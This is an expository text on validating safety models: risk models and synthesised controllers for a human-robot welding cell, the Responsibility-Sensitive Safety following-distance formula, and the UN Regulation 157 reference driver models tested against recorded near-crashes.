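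Checking for sensible and violent mismatches takes only logic, because both lie within the risk model. Imperceptible and unrealised mismatches involve the process, so a computer can find them by comparing the risk model with a process model. Checking whether the process model is right requires observing the real cell.

One reliable observation of a second worker disproves the one-worker constraint. A physical reason, such as a locked gate, is good evidence that a step is impossible, but no number of uneventful shifts can prove it. Removing unrealised steps is therefore risky. If the process model lacks a step only because its author forgot it, the removal deletes a correct part of the risk model.

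### From a hazard list to a safety controller

*Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to a welding cell at a UK company. A worker puts a part on the bench, and a collaborative robot arm carries it to the welder, helps weld it and brings it back. A light barrier guards the bench, and a laser range finder monitors the area around the welder.

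The hazard analysis listed three accidents: the robot hits the worker hard, the robot touches the worker, or sparks burn the worker. It also listed four situations that could lead to an accident, with requirements for making each one safe and resuming work afterwards. For example, if the worker is close to the running welder, the safety controller must switch the welder off and put the robot into a monitored stop, powered but not moving. The safety controller thus combines a runtime monitor with several fallbacks.

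*YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes the program that turns such a list into a model. For each risk factor, the engineer writes one condition for what is actually true ("the worker is at the welding spot") and another for what the sensor reports ("the range finder reads 'close'"). With both conditions, the model can represent a sensor that misses the worker. The engineer then lists the possible mitigations, such as an emergency stop or a monitored stop, and estimates how much each would disrupt production and annoy the worker.

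YAP also needs a table of how risk changes between modes of operation. In the example, risk rises by two points when the robot switches from a monitored stop to a mode in which it moves but adapts its speed to the worker's distance. If a mitigation or resumption specifies a switch that the table shows to be unsafe, YAP overrides it.

The engineer writes a model of the worker, robot and welder by hand, leaving gaps that YAP's output fills to produce a Markov decision process. The largest version in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) had seven risk factors. With three phases each, they could form up to 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, but with 15 constraints the risk space had only 122 states. The full decision process, which also tracks the robot, the worker and the parts, had 21,670 states and 102,263 transitions.

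The decision process leaves some choices open, such as which kind of stop to use. A policy specifies every one of these choices. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, searches for the policy that does best on a stated objective. The safety controller is the part of the policy that responds to hazards.

In one of the resulting policies, the worker approaches the welder while it is running. The range finder has a 5% chance of missing the worker, in which case the controller does nothing. Otherwise, the robot and welder complete one more work step, the controller triggers a protective stop, the worker leaves, and the cell then finishes its cycle.

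### What PRISM checked

The researchers first used PRISM to look for mistakes in the model. They checked whether each hazard was possible but not inevitable, whether the cell could finish a production cycle, and whether it could get stuck partway. For example, if the modelled worker could never reach the welder, even an unsafe controller would pass a test for welding injuries.

They then specified properties for the controller:

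- It detects the hazard on every path.
- It brings each active hazard to the mitigated phase and then to the inactive phase.
- The cell can finish its cycle after a hazard.
- The probability of avoiding an accident is above a set limit.
- The long-run probability of being in an accident state is below a set limit.

Whether a hazard or a completed cycle is possible depends only on which steps the model contains, so changing a probability from 5% to 10% doesn't affect the answer. The last two properties do depend on the probabilities.

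### Safety and productivity

Gleirscher and Calinescu added the risk factors one at a time and had PRISM find policies for three objectives. For each hazardous state that a policy could reach, they calculated the probability of returning to a safe state without an accident. The table gives the averages.

| Risk factors | Maximum productivity | Maximum potential for risk reduction | Best scores for the controller's effort and nuisance |
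| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 66% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 29% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 72% | 94% | 100% |

With seven factors, the most productive policy could reach at least one hazardous state that was certain to lead to an accident. Its objective rewarded finished work but did not penalize accidents. An engineer can prevent this by setting limits, similar to a chance constraint, on expected severity and accumulated risk.

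Each policy chose actions for the worker and the robot as well as for the controller, so the pursuit of productivity does not fully explain the differences in the table. The objective in the middle column was meant to stress-test the controller as hard as possible, and its policy for three factors did worst of all. The objective in the last column rewarded only the controller's actions, so the controller did not have to compete with the worker and robot to act first. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a high figure for a policy is therefore limited evidence that the controller itself is effective.

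Gleirscher and colleagues changed the model to deal with this. The controller now gets a turn after every physical action, and the worker's open choices are made at random, so PRISM can no longer choose cooperative actions for the worker. The new model still assumes that the controller can always respond before the next action, but a real controller on a slow processor might not.

### Testing on a digital twin

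Gleirscher and colleagues translated the chosen policy into executable code. Covid-19 restrictions limited access to the physical facilities, so they tested the controller on a digital twin, a detailed simulation that can exchange data with the real cell. They reused the properties from the model checking as test criteria.

The tests randomly varied a normal work scenario, for example by changing the starting conditions or how long the worker waits before acting. The method also calls for a misuse case, a similar scenario that the controller should fail, to confirm that the test can detect a failure. In the experiments, the controller made the cell more useful while keeping it largely free of accidents, and it could restart work automatically after certain hazards.

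These tests can find errors in translating the policy into code, and problems that appear only with more realistic movement and timing. But the simulated worker is also a model, so the tests cannot show how often real workers walk up to a running welder. *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) applied the same kind of synthesis to a mobile robot that carried out a machining process alongside a human operator in a prototype manufacturing cell.

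### Probabilities that began as guesses

Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from an industrial cell, so they used their best guesses for the probabilities. They assumed that the worker enters at a dangerous time on 10% of occasions, the range finder misses the worker 5% of the time, and an undetected hazard leads to an accident 20% of the time. The chance of an accident by this route is

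$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.001$$

or one in 1,000. The *YAP* paper uses 20%, 5% and 5% for the same cell, which gives one in 2,000. Both sets of figures were meant to illustrate the method, and PRISM would calculate precise results from either.

Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. If the limit is one accident in 10,000 occasions and the other two guesses are right, the range finder can miss at most one in 200 approaches. They can test that directly by switching the welder off and having someone walk towards it several thousand times. The worker's error rate is harder to measure, because people may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

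The 5% figure also assumes that failures are independent. If a forklift knocks the range finder out of alignment, the range finder may miss every approach until someone notices. The average failure rate over a year could still be 5%, but the controller would offer no protection during the weeks when the range finder was misaligned.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A model can pass all these checks and still omit a hazard. The published hazard list for the welding cell, which the researchers describe as partial, has no entry for a hot part burning the worker's hand. PRISM could prove that the controller handles every hazard in a model built from that list, and the worker could still get burned. Gleirscher accepts that a risk model covers only the risks analysts have identified, and that the framework cannot overcome this limit.

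Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find gaps in a risk model. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each step of the process and asks what would happen if it came too early, too late, in the wrong place or not at all. Considering "the robot returns the part too early", for example, could lead the team to identify the hot part as a hazard. Alternatively, the team can take each safety function and ask what would happen in every situation if it failed when needed or acted when not needed. An airbag that deploys when it is not needed may distract a human driver and cause a crash. In a self-driving car, the main danger is the impact of the bag itself.

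Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. For example, a worker might suffer a spark burn if the welder is running, the worker is close, and either the range finder fails or the controller responds too slowly. Each combination is a "minimal cut set" if removing any event from it would prevent the accident. Engineers can compare these sets with the risk model, and an event that matches no risk factor or modelled fault may be missing from the model. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the failure of a component to its consequences.

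All these methods depend on the situations that the team thinks to examine, and incident records can add others. In the 1980s, people often programmed industrial robots from inside the safety cage with the power on, and many accidents followed. An analysis limited to normal production would have missed them. Engineers can check whether the risk model contains a sequence of steps that leads to each recorded incident. If it doesn't, they have found an imperceptible mismatch. Records are less useful for a new kind of machine, and they often leave out events in which nobody was hurt.

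A third approach is to have separate teams build risk models of the same process. Gleirscher's algebra can combine the models, but it discards combinations in which the two models put a shared factor in different phases. These disagreements may point to errors, so the teams should compare their models before combining them.

The overlap between the teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so both have missed about five. This calculation, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams with similar training tend to find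 the same obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones, so the number missed is probably higher than the estimate.

The search can continue once the machine is in use. Gleirscher suggests running the risk model as a monitor that adds any states and transitions it observes that are missing from the model. In the welding cell, such a monitor could record a second worker if the light barrier and the range finder each detected someone at the same time. It would not record a burn from a hot part, because neither sensor measures temperature. That hazard would be more likely to appear in the factory's first-aid records.

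## How is a safe-distance rule validated?

Some safety models are much smaller than the welding cell's risk model and have all their assumptions in a single formula. The best-known one for road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

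Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable care not to harm others. It aims to guarantee that a car will never cause a collision. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another. The first rule leads to a formula for the safe following distance.

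### The formula

In the worst case RSS considers, the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond and is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The safe distance is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

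- The first term is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed, *v*ᵣ, during the response time ρ.
- The second is the extra distance it covers by accelerating at *a* during that time.
- The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has now reached. *b*ₘᵢₙ is the weakest braking the rear car may use.
- The fourth is the stopping distance of the front car, which has speed *v*_f. *b*ₘₐₓ is the hardest braking the rear car allows for.

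Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the response takes 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the first three terms are 15, 0.4 and 124 metres. Subtracting the fourth, 56.3 metres, gives a required gap of 83 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 82.7 metres and the required gap to 42 metres.

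The table starts from the 42-metre case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Required gap | Evidence for the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response takes 1 second | 66 m | Timing from sensor to brakes on the car's own hardware |
| No acceleration during the response | 34 m | A limit in the car's own software |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 83 m | Braking tests with worn tyres, heavy loads and wet roads |
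| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 53 m | Braking records from other vehicles, and a decision about how much to allow for |

Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds almost 5 metres to the safe distance. This is a problem for designs like those in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), where a computer outside the vehicle does part of the driving and network delay increases the response time.

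### What the theorem proves

Under RSS, a situation is "dangerous" when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds it may do anything within its acceleration limit, and after that it must brake at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than *b*ₘₐₓ.

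The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction over time. The cars start with a safe gap, which must become unsafe before they can touch. When the gap reaches the safe limit, it is just long enough for the proper response, so the cars do not collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car waits for a safe gap before it moves, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

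On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response applies to whichever distance became unsafe last. A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions happen on such a road if every car responds properly.

In the cut-in from the first section, with braking at 6 m/s², the required gap is 59 metres and the other driver leaves 25. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the other driver should stop moving across. If that driver continues, RSS requires the automated car to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. The evasive plan assumes the other driver will carry on as before. If that driver brakes hard after moving in, the theorem gives no guarantee, because it covers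 only traffic in which everyone responds properly.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the following-distance proof with KeYmaera X, the program used for the ACAS X proofs. Their version lists its preconditions, including that *b*ₘᵢₙ is smaller than *b*ₘₐₓ. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, had found that the formula can fail without this condition.

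The formula compares where the two cars would stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². If we ignore acceleration during the half-second response, the formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres. It therefore classifies a gap of 22 metres as safe, although the rear car would hit the front car after 2.6 seconds. Koopman and colleagues added a check on the smallest gap during braking, which requires an initial gap of 23.5 metres in this example. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, uses both the stopping-point check and the smallest-gap check.

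### Choosing the assumptions

The rear car cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake. Setting *b*ₘₐₓ very high makes the assumption safer, but in the limit the rear car has to treat every car ahead as already stationary, which would make the gap in the example 98 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, since the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open RSS software library, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

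The standard IEEE 2846 covers assumptions of this kind for any safety model, including RSS. According to an overview from its publisher (IEEE, 2022), the standard lists common driving scenarios and the quantities a safety model must make assumptions about in each. For following another vehicle, the quantity is that vehicle's maximum braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the quantities include the pedestrian's top speed. Each assumption is an upper or lower limit on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

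The speed a rule assumes for pedestrians can greatly affect how a car must drive. A literature review that accompanied the standard found top speeds for pedestrians crossing illegally at junctions of 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in others, which is about the top speed of the fastest Olympic sprinters. A pedestrian four metres from a car's path would reach it in 0.9 seconds at 4.6 m/s and in 0.3 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car that allowed for the higher speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

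The IEEE standard separates properties of a safety model that engineers can check by inspection, such as whether it includes the required assumptions, from those that need empirical evidence, such as whether it allows for people who break traffic rules. It sets no pass or fail criteria for a scenario. IEEE (2024) later published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to choose values, update them as a scene develops and validate them by analysing the safety model's output. The IEEE working group warns that following this practice does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

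### Fitting the formula to traffic

Recorded driving is one source of parameter values. In *AV Safety Metrics*, Elli (2021), a data scientist at Intel, used three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles at two sites on Los Angeles freeways. Elli classed car-following events as safety-critical if the driver slowed at 4 m/s² or more, which happened in 0.15% of cases, then used an optimiser to search for the values that brought the RSS distance closest to the gaps drivers kept. As a cross-check, the distance fitted to the safe events had to be at least as long as the gaps in the critical ones. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021), the paper on this work, presents the method as a way to calibrate RSS without a large set of collisions.

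The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds. For an automated car, Elli replaced it with an assumed 0.5 seconds. In the 42-metre example, a response time of 1.92 seconds would increase the required gap to 113 metres, so most of the benefit of automation in this calculation comes from the assumed response time, which was not fitted to the traffic data.

Even the fitted response time does not measure how fast people react, because different combinations of response time and braking can produce nearly the same distance. At 30 m/s, a response of 0.75 seconds with braking at 7 m/s² gives 41 metres, almost the same as 0.5 seconds with 6 m/s². At 10 m/s the two combinations give 13 and 10 metres, so recordings at many speeds help to tell them apart, but direct tests of response and braking are better. The fit also treats an event as safe if nobody braked hard, so a driver who tailgates a lorry at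 steady speed for an hour contributes only events counted as safe.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) took its braking value from a rule of thumb taught to German drivers, which is to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. With a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the car in front, RSS requires 48 metres at 100 km/h, close to the rule's 50 metres. These values are reasonable for picking out dangerous moments in motorway recordings, which was their purpose, but the match with the rule is not evidence that a particular car can brake at 6 m/s².

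Ordinary drivers often keep less distance than a safe-distance rule requires. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked one such rule against 14.3 million data points from Waymo's published recordings. Just over half of the drivers kept to it strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly. Some apparent violations were errors in the recordings, such as overlapping detections. This result alone doesn't show whether the drivers were taking risks or the rule was too strict.

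### Would there have been a collision?

A safe-distance rule can miss a danger or cause a false intervention. Lengthening the distance usually reduces misses but causes more false interventions. To count false interventions, engineers need a test for whether an intervention was necessary. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) proposes one for automatic emergency braking. The prediction behind an intervention counts as true if the car would have hit something had it not slowed down. The method checks this by replaying the event with the car's acceleration held constant, as though the driver were not paying attention, while all other road users move as recorded.

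Checking whether a replay without the intervention ends in a collision suits a system that brakes when a collision is imminent, but it would classify most Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) interventions as false. Suppose a car is 35 metres behind another, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and RSS requires the rear car to open the gap to at least 42 metres. If the front car never brakes, the replay ends without a collision. But in the worst case RSS assumes, with the front car braking at 8 m/s², the rear car could not have stopped in time. A fairer test for a preventive rule is whether the car would have collided if other road users had done the worst that was reasonably foreseeable. That test depends on the assumed limits, so engineers also need independent evidence of how often drivers brake that hard.

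In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined both sides of the trade-off. They took 5,923 normal car-following scenarios and 223 near-crashes from a study of ordinary driving in Shanghai. They considered RSS too conservative and changed the formula to use the car's most recent acceleration, if positive, instead of the maximum. For a car at constant speed, this shortens the gap in the example from 42 to 34 metres. They also added a minimum gap for stationary cars.

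They built both versions into two standard car-following controllers. In normal traffic, the modified version drove faster on average, kept shorter gaps and accelerated more comfortably. In the near-crashes, RSS made at least 80% of the events less severe than they were with the human driver. In most of the near-crashes, the modified version raised the average minimum time to collision (the time until impact if both cars hold their speed) from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. These figures cover only the car in front, so they do not show whether a vehicle behind ran into the braking car. The shorter distance also weakens the proof, which now holds only if the car does not start to accelerate harder during the response.

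### Braking earlier and more gently

Another way to make interventions acceptable is to make them mild. In *Vision Zero* (2019), the Mobileye researchers adapted RSS to cars with human drivers. They expected most drivers to accept mild interventions, much as drivers accept electronic stability control, and the few who did not could switch the system off. Ordinary emergency braking avoids false alarms by braking late and hard. The Mobileye version, automatic preventive braking, brakes earlier and more smoothly.

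Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Developing an improved automatic preventive braking system based on safety-critical car-following events*, simulated the original preventive braking system on dangerous events from the Shanghai study and found it less safe than emergency braking. They improved it by adding a response time, a safety buffer and a minimum following distance. The improved system prevented every crash with braking of up to 6.7 m/s², while two emergency-braking systems braked at up to 8.1 m/s² and still failed to prevent all of them. It was slightly more conservative than emergency braking but less conservative than RSS. Because every event was safety-critical, the test was a good check for missed dangers, but measuring how often the system would brake unnecessarily requires data from ordinary driving.

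### Dense traffic

At 30 m/s, with cars five metres long, a gap of 42 metres allows about 2,300 cars an hour in each lane. A gap of 83 metres allows about 1,200, well below what a busy motorway lane carries. Ahn and Kim report in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* that most simulation studies found RSS safe but harmful to traffic flow, because its distances were longer than necessary. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. Drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' recordings left an average gap of 1.05 seconds when they changed lane, which is 32 metres at 30 m/s. If drivers do the same in front of a car that needs 42 metres, that car has to keep dropping back.

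Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the objection, pointing out that an automated car's values can be less cautious because it can respond faster and brake more effectively than most human drivers. Their claim that RSS permits agile driving therefore depends on the figures in the table, especially on reliable braking at 6 m/s² or more.

Later researchers have looked for ways to shorten the safe distance without assuming better brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, describes an extension that lets a car swerve as well as brake, which makes more situations count as safe. It also suggests accounting for turn signals, since they warn nearby road users. Each extension adds something to validate, such as whether the next lane is empty. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*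 (2025) criticises how RSS allocates blame, because a driver who departs from the proper response may be held responsible even when the departure helped other road users.

### Ice and worn brakes

Braking depends on the road as well as the car. If a slippery surface halves both cars' braking in the example, to 3 and 4 m/s², the required gap rises from 42 to 68 metres. The two cars may also have different grip on the same road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

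With both cars at 25 m/s, the calculated required gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each car can brake. It is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 to 1 *g* and the front car at 0.7 to 1 *g*. If the rear car is on ice and can manage only 0.05 to 0.1 *g*, it is 695 metres. No single gap suits all conditions, because one long enough for the worst case would be intolerable on a dry summer day.

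Their proposal, which Intel funded, divides the operational design domain into many smaller ones, such as "flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph". Engineers prove RSS safe for the worst values within each small domain, and the car switches between domains as conditions change. The proof for each domain stays exact, and the uncertainty shifts to whether the car has picked the right domain. Engineers can test that separately, for instance by recording how often the car selects "dry" on roads that are actually icy.

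More recent work lets software choose the values. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts a car's safety limits to its surroundings using a model trained on images and text. It argues that values fitted to average human driving may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting the movements of other vehicles, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their recent paths. These estimates make predictions more realistic but would be a weak basis for a safe distance, because a few seconds of cruising don't show how hard a car can brake. In either design, a learned estimate becomes one of the proof's assumptions, and engineers have to validate it like any other.

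### When the sensors are wrong

The formula uses measured speeds and distances. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated gap in the example is almost 4 metres too short. If they miss the car, the software has no gap to calculate. Koopman and colleagues note that any series of measurements has some chance of being badly wrong, so no proof about a real car can be perfect.

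Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, in which at least two independent systems should be able to detect any object and each can be validated separately on recorded data. They aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to support that target. The estimate holds if the systems fail independently. Two systems that each fail dangerously in one hour out of 32,000 would then both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if heavy spray blinds both systems in one hour out of a million, they fail together a thousand times as often as the target allows, and 100,000 hours of recordings would probably not contain an example.

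## Do the reference drivers used in regulation behave like careful human drivers?

RSS sets a safety requirement by calculating a distance. Regulators can also ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash. To test this in simulation, they need a reference driver model, which is a simulated human driver in the same situation as the automated car. If the reference driver avoids a collision and the car does not, the car fails the test. A reference driver that reacts too slowly would let dangerous cars pass, so engineers have to validate it like any other safety model.

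The best-known reference drivers are in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems for motorways and came into force in January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. The 2023 text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) separates preventable crashes from unpreventable ones by what a "competent and careful" human driver could do, and it offers two driver models as guidance for telling them apart. Both models can brake but not steer, and they cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower vehicle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly.

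### A driver with a fixed delay

The simpler model is usually known as the Competent and Careful Driver Model, but "fixed-delay model" describes it better. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane. The model starts to react when the car moves further out.
2. Perceiving the risk takes 0.4 seconds.
3. Getting to the brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
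4. The model then brakes, but only if the time to collision is less than two seconds.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 *g*, or 7.6 m/s².

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, so its side is 0.8 metres from the line. If it moves sideways at 1 m/s, it passes the 0.375-metre limit after 0.375 seconds and crosses the line about 0.4 seconds later. The model starts to brake 1.15 seconds after the car passes the limit, when the car is already 0.73 metres over the line. At half the sideways speed, the car would be only 0.15 metres over. The fixed delay is therefore most harmful in the fastest cut-ins, which leave the least time to brake.

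The two-second threshold can delay braking further. In the earlier cut-in, with the gap closing at 5 m/s, the model would not brake until the gap had shrunk from 25 metres to 10. If the other driver holds a steady speed, braking hard at that point keeps the gap above about 7 metres.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces the model's values to emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers in Japan. Such experiments can measure how quickly a person reaches the brake and how hard they press it, but they are less useful for finding out when a driver in traffic decides that a neighbouring car is changing lane.

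### A driver who brakes in proportion to the danger

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, begins with a sideways check. If the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the automated car, the model compares two times:

$$\frac{\text{sideways gap}}{\text{sideways speed}} < \frac{\text{gap ahead} + \text{length of both cars}}{\text{closing speed}} + 0.1$$

The left side is the time until the other car moves into the automated car's path. The right side is roughly the time until the automated car has completely passed the other car. If the inequality holds, the cars could collide.

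The model then calculates two following distances. Both use the RSS formula without its acceleration term, with a response time of 0.75 seconds and braking of up to 7 m/s² by the other car. The "safe" distance lets the automated car brake comfortably, at 4 m/s², and includes a two-metre margin. The "unsafe" distance requires braking at 6 m/s². Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a score, which is 0 when the gap is longer than the safe distance and rises steadily to 1 as it shrinks to the unsafe distance. The model multiplies this score by 4 m/s² to get the braking.

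In the same cut-in, the safe distance is 92 metres and the unsafe distance is 53. The actual gap of 25 metres gives a score of 1, so the model brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.75 seconds, long before the fixed-delay model would. At a gap of 75 metres, the score would be about 0.5 and the braking 2 m/s². A separate score covers imminent collisions and assumes that the other car holds its speed. Here it would apply only at gaps below 6.9 metres, and braking would reach its maximum of 6 m/s² at 5.8 metres.

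The two models can give different answers about whether a crash was preventable. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s, and a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, starts moving into its lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.9 metres wide and 5 metres long. The fixed-delay model starts braking after 1.5 seconds, with less than 5 metres left, and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 8 m/s. The fuzzy model starts braking after 0.75 seconds, with 12.5 metres left, and avoids the collision by just under 2 metres. A manufacturer whose car crashed here could call the crash unpreventable under the fixed-delay model but not under the fuzzy model.

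However, a model that brakes early may also brake for a car that isn't changing lane. In the cut-in with a 25-metre gap, the right side of the inequality is 7.1 seconds and the sideways gap is 1.6 metres, so a sideways speed of 0.23 m/s satisfies it, and drivers can drift that fast within their lane. If the other car drifted 30 centimetres in 1.2 seconds and then straightened up, the fuzzy model would already have braked at 4 m/s². The fixed-delay model would not react, because the car never left the 0.375-metre zone.

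### Replaying 38 near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both models with recordings of drivers who had faced dangerous cut-ins. The recordings came from SHRP2, a US study that put cameras, radar and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. The SHRP2 researchers searched the data for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, and had experts review what they found.

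A database search gave 685 cut-ins, of which three were crashes and 682 near-crashes. The number fell to 38 in three steps:

- An earlier project had time to review only 209 near-crashes, so it took the first 209 with usable data.
- It kept 51 of these. It excluded cut-ins at very low speed, on curved roads or with poor recordings, those that did not look dangerous, those where the driver steered instead of braking, and those where distraction had contributed.
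- Olleja and colleagues removed 11 more because the video did not show the other car well enough, and two because they could not tell when the driver began to brake.

For each remaining event, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path by marking its position in the video. They used counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with one element changed. They removed the human driver's braking from the moment it reached 0.2 m/s² and kept that driver's car at a constant speed until the driver model braked. The other car always followed its recorded path.

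They also ran each event with no braking, and the cars collided in 24 of the 38 events. In the other 14, the cars missed each other without braking, so those events show when a model brakes but not whether its braking prevents a crash.

| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the human | – | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
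| Median difference | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Median position of the other car when braking began | 0.23 m before the line | 0.24 m over the line | 0.30 m before the line |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All three collisions happened when the other car moved across quickly, as expected from the model's fixed delay. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is not a competent and careful driver in a near-crash, because it does not account for urgency. None of the four events in which the model did not brake ended in a collision. In three of them, the other car was accelerating away, and the time to collision was above two seconds by the time the model was ready to brake.

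The fuzzy model braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. The timing shows that it often responded to small movements well before the lane change began, even though its median for the other car's position is close to the human median.

### How careful were the humans?

The Regulation's standard is a competent and careful driver, so the volunteers are a useful comparison only if we know how careful they were. About 66% of the drivers in the 38 events were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. Young drivers have less experience and tend to notice hazards later.

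The way SHRP2 found its near-crashes also affects which drivers are in the sample. The search relied on sudden braking, so it usually missed drivers who noticed the other car early and eased off the accelerator, who are some of the most careful. It also missed some of the least careful drivers, who noticed nothing and avoided a crash by luck. The 14 events that needed no response show that this can happen. Olleja and colleagues think the careful drivers are the larger missing group.

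They excluded mild events, which probably skewed the sample towards riskier drivers. They also excluded distracted drivers, which skewed it towards safer ones, although distraction contributed to only 6.3% of the 685 cut-ins. Overall, they believe the sample is closer to average or slightly worse drivers than to competent and careful drivers.

If they are right, the case against the fixed-delay model is strong, because it reacted later than people who were no better than average and crashed where they did not. The case against the fuzzy model is weaker, because a careful driver ought to brake earlier than an average one. The study cannot determine how much earlier is reasonable. Braking for a car two lanes away is hard to defend, but braking a median of 0.7 seconds earlier might simply be careful driving.

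The collision counts need more caution, mainly because the sample is small. The human drivers had no collisions because the researchers chose events in which they had avoided a crash, but this choice probably made little difference, since only three of all 685 cut-ins ended in one. If the 24 events that needed a response were a random sample of such cut-ins, three collisions in 24 would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 31%. The fuzzy model's zero collisions would be compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

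### Three kinds of data

An earlier study was more favourable to the fuzzy model. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared the fuzzy model, which they had developed, with RSS and the two models that the Regulation contained at the time. They argue that the other three leave out anticipation, because each modelled driver either does nothing or brakes fully. Defensive drivers brake gently in advance to avoid emergencies. In the study's simulations, anticipation greatly reduced unpreventable crashes. Mattas and colleagues also checked how well the models classified real traffic, found the fuzzy model the most suitable, and proposed it for the Regulation.

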